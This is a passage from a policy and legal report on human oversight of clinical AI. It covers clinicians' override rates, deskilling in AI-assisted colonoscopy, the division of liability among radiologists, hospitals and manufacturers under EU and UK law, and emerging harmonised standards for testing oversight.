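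When radiologists recalled women whose scans the software had tagged "normal", they found one cancer for every 95 women recalled, compared with one for every two or three when they accepted a safety net alert. Overriding the "normal" tag found 20 cancers that the software alone would have missed, and a programme has to decide whether that justifies the many false alarms. A practice with one radiologist has no consensus conference, so its radiologist would need an arrangement with another hospital to get the same help.

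### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Most research on overrides in routine care concerns medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, an interaction or a dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, most often because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

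This range is wide partly because alerts differ in quality. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who ignored all of these alerts would have been right more than nine times in ten, though she would also have ignored the few that mattered. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit.

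Some overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in American primary care, where doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Of 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

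These findings do not fully apply to newer AI. A medication alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, so she can override it by carrying on with her own plan. But accepting a reply drafted by AI or a scan it has marked is often easier than rejecting it. High override rates for alerts therefore do not show that clinicians will resist AI whose output is the default.

Better targeting seems to increase acceptance. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, a machine learning system that raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of these alerts. But for some of the accepted alerts, doctors only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than changing a treatment.

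In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied 461 visits to an American virtual clinic in which AI software had suggested a diagnosis and treatment. The physicians' decisions differed from the suggestions in 43% of visits. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations in 20.8% of all visits and the physicians' in 11.3%, and rated them equally in the rest. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the physicians were better at adapting to what patients told them during the consultation.

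Some of these departures may not have been overrides, because physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice and nobody recorded whether they did. The experts also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the software's maker funded the study. The sample excluded cases in which the software had low confidence and gave no advice, and physicians might have compared better on those.

In the ear study, clinicians who first disagreed with the AI's diagnosis were right 95.9% of the time when they then accepted it, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

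A hospital cannot tell from its override rate alone whether clinicians are using good judgement or being neglectful. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. The hospital has to review a sample of cases to find out which.

### Whether clinicians lose their skill

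Clinicians who work with AI every day may get worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to find and remove growths in the bowel. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

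The main criticism is that the study was not randomised. The patients in the second period may have been healthier or been examined for different reasons, and detection may vary with the season. The fall in detection remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences the researchers recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal and identifies no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

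A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
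| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The increase with AI was statistically significant for the inexperienced group. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. The experienced group could still have had a moderate loss, because the plausible range runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That group also gained nothing from the AI, so it may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

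The endoscopists in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI, while those in the Polish study were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI, but less so for human oversight, because an overseer has to catch errors while AI is in use. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use, but doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

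One possible cause is that doctors who wait for the software to highlight a growth may search less of the image themselves. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

Even a modest loss of skill can greatly weaken oversight. Suppose software misses 50 of 1,000 growths, and an endoscopist would find 80% of those 50. Together they miss ten. If her own detection falls by a fifth, about the relative fall in the Polish study, she finds 64% of the 50 and they miss 18. She may not notice the change, because the software still finds the other 950. The real effect could be smaller or larger, since doctors and software tend to miss the same difficult cases.

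Doctors in training may never learn to do a task without AI, a related risk that Omeljančiuk and colleagues call "never-skilling". They would then have no independent judgement to compare with the AI's output, and CORA's users caught its errors only when they had one. The Norwegian results are somewhat reassuring, because the inexperienced endoscopists did no worse after the AI than before it. But all of them had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies when the trial began.

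### What hospitals can do

Hospitals can make it easier for clinicians to act when they disagree with AI. However, the paper *The EU AI Act* cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the law's obligations. The table compares four measures with Article 26 of the law and with the clinical version of meaningful human control.

| Measure | Evidence | Article 26 | Meaningful human control |
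|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Hospitals use it, but its effect is unclear | Not stated | Required |
| Protected review time | Faster screening misses more abnormalities | Arguably, as "necessary support" | Implied by the room to deliberate |
| Authority to suspend a tool | Little direct evidence | The hospital must suspend a risky tool | Covers only the clinician's choice in a particular case |
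| Regular unassisted practice | Conflicting | Arguably, as part of "necessary competence" | Not one of the five requirements |

US law protects review time in cytology by limiting each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, with a lower limit for shorter shifts. Over eight hours, this leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. A machine-assisted slide counts as half a slide if the screener checks only the areas the machine selected and finds nothing abnormal, but as one and a half if she goes on to examine the whole slide. A full examination therefore uses three times as much of her daily limit, so her employer cannot expect her to finish as many slides. A hospital could count AI outputs in the same way, with extra time for each one that a clinician investigates.

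Moriarty told Paxton that the limit's original numbers had no scientific basis. Supervisors are supposed to set a limit for each screener according to performance and reassess it every six months, but another pathologist estimated that at least 95% of screeners had the maximum. Under the rule, quoted in a public comment by ASCT (2012), an American professional society for cytology, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Some regulators prefer a lower limit. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least six minutes each.

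Authority to suspend a tool matters most when something goes wrong outside office hours. If scan-reading software starts flagging twice as many X-rays as usual on a Saturday, the radiologist on duty needs to know whether she can switch it off or has to wait for a committee on Monday. Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for suspending a tool that may present a risk, but lets the hospital decide who can do so. That authority is also of little use without another way to do the work. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because software reads the normal scans may be unable to suspend the software without closing the service.

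Regular unassisted practice is difficult to arrange. Occasional practice may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists were still performing colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Patients can also lose the benefit of the software when clinicians practice without it. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women, so 1,000 unassisted screenings could mean one missed cancer.

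Radiologists can avoid most of this problem by reading the images before seeing the AI's opinion, although they may search less carefully if they know the AI will check the images too. They could also practise on old scans whose outcomes are known, which puts no patient at risk and shows the hospital whether they can still find what the software misses.

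## Who is accountable for safety and for harm

A radiologist who had 30 seconds for a scan and nobody to call may still have to explain a missed tumour. Whether that is fair depends on what she is accountable for. Making the software safe, answering for the decision about the patient, and paying compensation are separate responsibilities, and they often fall to different parties. Answering for the decision means explaining it and perhaps facing a professional regulator. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for example, the hospital normally pays when an employed doctor is negligent, but the doctor can still lose her licence.

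### Safety, decisions and compensation

The AI Act is mostly about safety, and meaningful human control is mostly about decisions. Neither tells an injured patient whom to sue.

| | Provider | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety: AI Act** | Designs, tests and documents the system | Follows the instructions, assigns overseers, monitors use | No direct duty if employed |
| **Safety: meaningful human control** | Makes the system respond to human reasons | Gives clinicians room to disagree | Knows what the tool assumes |
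| **Decisions: AI Act** | Answers for the design | Explains the AI's role in some Annex III decisions | Left to other law |
| **Decisions: meaningful human control** | An engineer may be responsible, in the philosophical version | A manager may be responsible, in the same version | Responsible, in the clinical version |
| **Harm: AI Act** | Fines, but no compensation | Fines, but no compensation | No rule for employees |
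| **Harm: meaningful human control** | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, and the money goes to the state. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital that assigned an untrained overseer might pay no fine.

The Act can still affect who pays. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) points out that it does not regulate liability directly but shapes it by creating safety duties. A patient's lawyer can cite a breach of those duties as evidence of carelessness. The requirement for human oversight may also work against clinicians, because a person assigned to supervise a system looks responsible when it fails.

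Under the philosophical version of meaningful human control, an engineer may be responsible for a decision, while Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold the clinician responsible. Their position gives patients a clear person to question, but it concentrates accountability on someone who may have had little say in how the system works.

### Accountability without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

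One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them just when the sensors had failed. Blaming only "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

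Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier used the term "liability sponge" for a human who takes on legal responsibility for a machine's mistakes. In medicine, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used the term "liability sinks" in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink involves legal claims, whereas a moral crumple zone involves blame in general. A doctor whose hospital pays the damages but who loses her reputation is in a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink.

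Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a clinic could create a liability sponge without intending to. The clinic buys software that detects sepsis better than doctors. Since checking an output takes less time than a full assessment, managers make the doctors "controllers" and give each of them more patients. The doctors have so little time per case that most accept what the software suggests. When it misses a case, the doctor's name is on the decision, although the clinic designed the workflow and the manufacturer designed the software.

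Automation bias makes this more troubling because it is a predictable effect of the set-up. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using AI. An organisation that knows this and still relies on one hurried reviewer has contributed to the errors that follow.

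The liability sink is more convincing as an account of whom patients will accuse than of who will lose in court, because courts generally compare a doctor with competent colleagues, not with a perfect reviewer. Most of the doctors in Biro's experiment missed each faulty AI-drafted message, so a doctor who missed the same error in practice could argue that her colleagues would have too. That defence could fail, because a court can decide that a common practice was itself unreasonable, and an expert who already knows where the tumour was will find it easier to see on the scan. Even a doctor who wins may spend years under investigation.

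### Whether AI is another member of the team

Medicine has long dealt with shared responsibility. A surgeon who removes a breast because a pathologist reported cancer is not normally negligent if the pathologist mixed up two samples. She was entitled to rely on a competent colleague unless she had reason to suspect an error. Courts can divide damages among several parties, and hospitals are responsible for their staff's mistakes. On this view, clinical AI needs no new theory of responsibility, because it is one more contribution on which a doctor may reasonably rely.

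Critics reply that an AI recommendation differs from other contributions. Giorgetti and colleagues contrast it with an X-ray or a heart tracing, which records the patient's condition and leaves the reasoning to the doctor. Decision support combines that information with medical knowledge and produces a conclusion that the doctor could act on without further reasoning. The doctor can check the steps of a simple rule-based tool, but even the engineers of a deep learning system may be unable to explain a particular output.

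*Clinical AI requires living oversight* (Dias Costa, Correia and Nunes, 2026) describes how, after a patient is harmed, the clinician can blame the algorithm, the hospital can point to its compliance with standards, and the developer can say the user made a mistake. Each may be partly right, but the patient is left with nobody who accepts responsibility.

Opacity alone does not invalidate the comparison with a team. Pathologists cannot always say exactly why a cell looks malignant, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Doctors rely on the pathologist's training and on drug trials. They could likewise rely on an opaque model if it has been well tested, including on patients like theirs.

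The more important difference is that a colleague can answer for a mistake. The surgeon can ask the pathologist to look at the slide again, the hospital can retrain the pathologist, and the patient can sue. Software can't be held responsible in this way, so the team is complete only if the manufacturer takes on that responsibility by investigating errors, disclosing what it finds and paying when its product was at fault. Liability law determines how much of this the manufacturer has to do.

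### What an injured patient has to prove

Medical negligence is usually based on fault. The patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Judges rely heavily on medical experts to say what that standard was. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, as long as the opinion stands up to logical scrutiny.

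AI could change the standard doctors are held to, so that a doctor who at first has to justify using a new tool may later have to justify not using it. Tambone and colleagues propose a concept of professional exigibility, under which doctors can be expected to use a validated tool only once it is sufficiently established, accessible and integrated into clinical work. Good trial results would therefore not be enough to fault a doctor whose hospital never bought the software.

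Guidance for hospitals can also influence what courts expect. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have recommended that hospitals set up AI governance and report adverse events to their boards. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says that these standards may be aspirational for many hospitals and that accreditation does not yet depend on them, but that it is plausible they will affect liability.

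Under product liability law, a patient can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

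This is hard to prove against a company that holds all the technical information. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, lists the obstacles: learning how the AI works inside, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the AI caused the bad outcome. Cohen is discussing litigation in general terms, and the EU directive reduces some of these problems:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
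- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions. However, they remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates and cannot exclude their liability to an injured patient by contract.

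Because of the presumption about safety rules, Article 14 could matter in compensation claims. If a scan-reading program breached Article 14 by hiding an important warning, a patient harmed as a result might not have to prove separately that the program was defective. But the postponement of the high-risk rules delays this possible benefit, and the grace period may deny it to patients harmed by older designs.

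The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer reports no successor. Patients with claims about decision support may have lost little, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human then made the harmful decision. The stated reason was that the damage can be traced to the human. That reasoning depends on the human having had real control, which critics of the liability sink dispute.

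### One missed tumour under these rules

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a chest X-ray showing a small tumour behind his heart. A radiologist using AI software reports the image as normal, and another hospital finds the cancer 14 months later. The software's instructions warn that it often misses tumours in this position. In one version, the software marked nothing and the radiologist agreed. In the other, it marked the tumour, but she mistook it for a blood vessel and rejected the mark. Assume that the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

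| | She followed a wrong AI | She overrode a correct AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence by the radiologist** | Depends on whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour | Depends on whether a competent radiologist could have dismissed the mark |
| **Hospital's liability** | Usually covers her negligence, and perhaps its own if it gave her too little time | The same |
| **Manufacturer's liability** | Possible, if the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect | Unlikely, unless its design encouraged her to ignore it |
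| **Article 14** | Breached only if the product did not make effective oversight possible | The power to override worked as intended |
| **Clinical version of meaningful human control** | Missing if she had no real chance to judge the scan herself | Probably present, although her judgement was wrong |

If the radiologist followed the software, its failure to flag the tumour is a weak defence, because the instructions included a warning to be careful with this part of the image. A hospital that never passed on the warning would share the fault. She has a better defence if the tumour was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it.

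The man could also sue the manufacturer, but a single missed tumour does not prove a defect. If the instructions state that the software finds 60% of tumours behind the heart, it will miss 40 in every 100 even when it works as described. He would have a much stronger case if the hospital's records showed that it found only 30%, particularly if the manufacturer knew. If the court finds both the manufacturer and the radiologist responsible, the directive does not let the manufacturer pay him less because of her mistake. They can settle their shares between themselves afterwards.

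If she overrode the software, the manufacturer can say that its product worked. The log contains the software's mark on the right spot and her rejection of it, which is strong evidence for the man. A note explaining why the shadow looked like a vessel would help her. So would evidence that the software marked vessels as tumours many times a day, since a manufacturer should foresee that radiologists will start to dismiss such marks.

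He must also show that the delay changed the outcome, and in England this requirement can defeat a claim even when the negligence is clear. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor failed to refer a patient, which delayed his cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Because that chance had been below 50% from the start, the patient could not prove that he would probably have survived with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords refused compensation for the lost chance. French courts can compensate patients for losing a chance. The same missed tumour could therefore lead to different payments in England and France, even if hospitals in both countries used the same software.

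The second version of the case is uncomfortable for supporters of meaningful human control because the radiologist used the independent judgement they want to protect, and the patient was harmed as a result. Protecting clinicians who depart from AI recommendations for good reasons means accepting that they will sometimes be wrong. The patient can still be compensated if payment does not depend on punishing the radiologist.

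### How jurors and the public assign blame

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a similar pair of cases in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly varied what participants were told about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

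| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Participants were not clearly more lenient toward a radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI than toward one who used no AI, but they were considerably harsher toward one who contradicted a correct AI. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept the software's marks even when she doubts them, so some patients will have unnecessary scans or biopsies.

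Information about the AI's error rates changed these judgements. When participants learned that many of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned that it rarely missed one, the share fell from 50% to 34%. The effects were smaller for lung cancer. Hospitals that keep good data on an AI's performance may therefore help their clinicians defend themselves in court as well as interpret scans.

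*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, showed each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar leniency.

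People also tend to look to the doctor first. Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2021) surveyed US physicians and members of the public for *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*. They asked who should be liable for an error in care that involved AI:

| Who should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66% | 57% |
| The company that sold the AI | 33% | 44% |
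| The health care organisation | 23% | 29% |

This pattern matches what Elish's theory would predict, but it does not show that the blame is undeserved. Respondents may reasonably think that whoever makes the final decision should answer for it. Unlike the respondents in the two experiments, real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and in most of Europe judges decide malpractice cases without a jury. The results also do not show how people would divide blame if they learned that the hospital had allowed 30 seconds per scan.

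The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body set up by the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), received about 750 responses to a call for evidence. Between 77% and 88% of each main group thought that liability law was insufficient for AI or had gaps. Patients and members of the public were more critical than industry: 75% of them called the law insufficient, while 62% of industry respondents thought that existing laws worked in most cases. The Commission asked people to consider both clinicians who wrongly override AI and those who wrongly follow it, and opinions on who should be liable varied widely. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the British public.

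### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Many reformers want to divide accountability according to who has control. At a meeting described by Harvard Medical School, participants recommended that clinicians stay legally responsible for care and that AI companies accept a portion of the liability when widely adopted tools cause harm. This is a modest change in principle, but "a portion" leaves the amount open, and companies and hospitals will disagree about it in expensive cases.

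The UK's National Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, health care organisations, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a health care organisation should state which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility once a product is in use. The Commission also wants a toolkit for organisations to check whether they are ready for AI, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and work across the UK's governments to ensure that patients have access to redress.

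Contracts of this kind would have helped in the case of the missed tumour, for example by making the hospital clearly responsible for telling radiologists about the weak spot behind the heart. But the patient is not a party to the contract and may never see it. Cohen warns in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* that existing agreements can shift liability between companies and hospitals and make lawsuits harder to bring. Patients benefit from a contract that divides the work clearly only if it does not also hide who will pay.

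The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA will begin by trialling ways to monitor AI devices after deployment. It also promised draft guidance by December on how manufacturers should manage changes to their devices, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). These safety measures may prevent some injuries, but they do not settle who compensates an injured patient.

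Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition of the liability sink but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. The organisation argues that responsibility should lie with whoever can best control or reduce a risk, which is a sensible principle even though the organisation has an obvious interest in moving costs from doctors to manufacturers. In the case of the tumour behind the heart, the manufacturer would be responsible for the software's blind spot, the hospital for the time allowed for reading the image, and the radiologist for whether she looked there.

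Dias Costa and colleagues propose "living oversight", in which people continuously supervise a system in use and share responsibility for it. They object that certification assesses a product at one moment, although the software and its use keep changing. Their measures include audits after deployment, enforceable redress, and dynamic consent, which lets patients revisit their choices. An audit might have revealed the blind spot before the man's X-ray. The risk is that when developers, clinicians, hospitals and regulators share responsibility, each expects the others to act, so every continuing duty would need a named owner.

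Another option is to separate compensation from blame. The Nordic countries have patient insurance schemes that pay for many avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. In the tumour case, compensation under such a scheme would depend mainly on whether better care could have avoided the harm, and the scheme might pay in both versions. The radiologist would have less reason to follow the software out of fear. But manufacturers would also have less reason to improve their products, unless the insurer could recover money from them when a defect caused the injury.

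Bauer presents a mathematical model of contracts for human oversight in which a company promises to pay a penalty if its human back-up fails. The company is penalised, not the individual overseers. For example, a firm might check AI-read scans for hospitals that cannot easily see whether its reviewers are any good. A firm with capable reviewers can afford to promise a large payment for each failure because it will seldom have to pay, while a firm whose reviewers sign off on everything cannot. The promise therefore helps hospitals tell the two apart.

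Let *v* be the client's loss from a failure and *θ* the probability that the client can prove it. To compensate the client fully on average, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

Suppose a failure costs the client €300,000 and the client can prove 60% of failures. The firm must promise at least €500,000 for each proven failure, or 1.67 times the loss. If courts enforce the promise only up to the actual loss, the client recovers an average of €180,000 per failure (0.6 × €300,000), and the promise no longer distinguishes good firms from bad ones. Failures are harder to prove if the client checks the work with the same AI model that made the error, because the check may repeat the mistake.

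Since a 2015 decision, English courts have refused to enforce such a promise if the payment is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer's central idea is that this limit can reinforce itself. Courts will allow more than the actual loss only if they see a legitimate interest in keeping human reviewers capable, but in the model that interest exists only where large promises already separate good firms from bad ones. The law can therefore settle at either of two stable limits. With Bauer's figures for England, the limit rises to a higher level if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, and falls back to plain compensation if they expect less.

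A firm's promise is also worth no more than the firm can pay. If insurers stopped covering AI risks for long enough, large promises would no longer be credible, and the courts' limit could fall to plain compensation. If it did, it would stay there even after insurers resumed coverage.

A computer has checked the core of the proof, so these consequences follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions are open to challenge. The model assumes that courts either enforce a clause in full or cut it to compensation, and that firms always promise the largest amount the law could allow. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, set the figures from legal sources and earlier modelling instead of estimating them from data. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised an interest in preserving human capability.

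The model fits a hospital that buys review from an outside radiology company better than one that employs its own radiologists. Even there, Bauer thinks the parties could avoid the limit by making the oversight itself a main duty of the contract. For example, a hospital could agree to pay the full fee only if the company's reviewers catch a set share of errors planted among the scans.

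## What evidence of compliance can and cannot establish

Most evidence about human oversight concerns preparation, such as an override button, a training course or a named overseer. An assessor has to decide how much they can infer from that preparation about what happens when the software is wrong. By contrast, a hospital that pays a review company for catching planted errors can measure the result it pays for.

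### What an assessor sees

Before a provider can market a high-risk system, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets its legal requirements. For most AI medical devices, a notified body will examine the provider's evidence, but it will not assess the hospitals that later use the device. National authorities can ask for a hospital's evidence, but they will probably do so mostly after something has gone wrong. The same assessor may therefore never examine both the product and the people who oversee it.

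For the software that often misses tumours behind the heart, the technical file describes how the provider designed and tested it. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, published by the German technology association VDE (2026), notes that this file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A good file can show that the provider knew about the blind spot and chose a response, such as a warning beside each image. It does not establish whether the warning works in a hospital with older screens and busier radiologists.

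The instructions for use prove that the provider disclosed the weakness, but not that the hospital passed the warning on or that a radiologist remembers it on her eightieth scan of the day.

Usability tests come closer to real use because people operate the product. If 15 radiologists each try to reject a mark and all succeed, the function is evidently easy to find, although with so few people the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. They were also told to reject the mark, whereas at work a radiologist first has to suspect that it is wrong.

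A hospital's training records prove that a doctor attended a course. The Spanish AI agency AESIA (2025), in a non-binding guide to Article 14, recommends adding an evaluation, which would prove that she understood the material at the time. Passing it is still weak evidence that she will notice errors, since flawed advice misled physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study even after 20 hours of training. A document assigning her as overseer proves that she has the job, but an assessor who wants to know whether she has time to do it should ask for the staff roster and the number of scans per shift.

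Logs are more informative because they record events. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists model versions, inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions and overrides among the things to record. AESIA wants the log to contain both the system's proposed action and the person's final action. An assessor could use such a log to establish that a radiologist accepted a "normal" result 16 seconds after opening the images, but not whether she had examined an easy scan properly or barely looked at it.

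AESIA's guide ends with a list of 32 items of documentation that providers and deployers can prepare. These are requirements documents, manuals, governance models and descriptions of procedures. None of them records how many wrong outputs the overseers noticed, although the guide recommends a way to measure this.

### Harmonised standards and the draft on human oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but does not specify how a manufacturer should demonstrate this. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill this gap. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees with this "presumption of conformity" has to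 show why.

The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not use them has to devise its own method and defend it. Most manufacturers will probably prefer the standards, so the people who write them will have a large say in what "effectively" means in practice. The presumption applies to the product, so a hospital that buys a conforming program still has to meet its own duties under Article 26.

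As of late 2026, there is no harmonised standard on human oversight. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so complying with it is weak evidence that a radiologist can oversee a particular program.

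The planned oversight standard has also moved to a different document. VDE and AESIA both describe EN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, however, the draft of that document, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was titled "Logging", and human oversight now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the separate draft in August, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and accepted comments until 7 October. Manufacturers can already use the draft as guidance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

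The draft goes beyond the wording of Article 14 in some places. Its table of contents, published by DIN, includes a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload of the overseer, and limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. The value of the testing clause will depend on whether the final standard sets a pass mark, because if manufacturers can choose their own, a weak result might still count as compliance.

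The draft recognises retrospective review as one category of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention in response to alerts. This fits Baum and Laux's view that Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. But the draft's clause on keeping reviewers independent appears under remote biometric identification, so radiologists may not benefit from it. The standard is for all sectors and mainly for organisations that put AI on the market, so it is unlikely to include rules on how many scans a radiologist should read in an hour.

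CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure to speed up the AI standards. Under the approach in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, manufacturers could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with known but uncorrected weaknesses.

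Outsiders have limited means of checking this work. DIN sells the draft for at least €105.20, which is a small cost for a manufacturer but discouraging for a patient group that wants to read several standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

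### Checklists, tests and four conditions

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items based on Article 14, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers supervise the system for a set time, and assessors measure whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the errors accurately.

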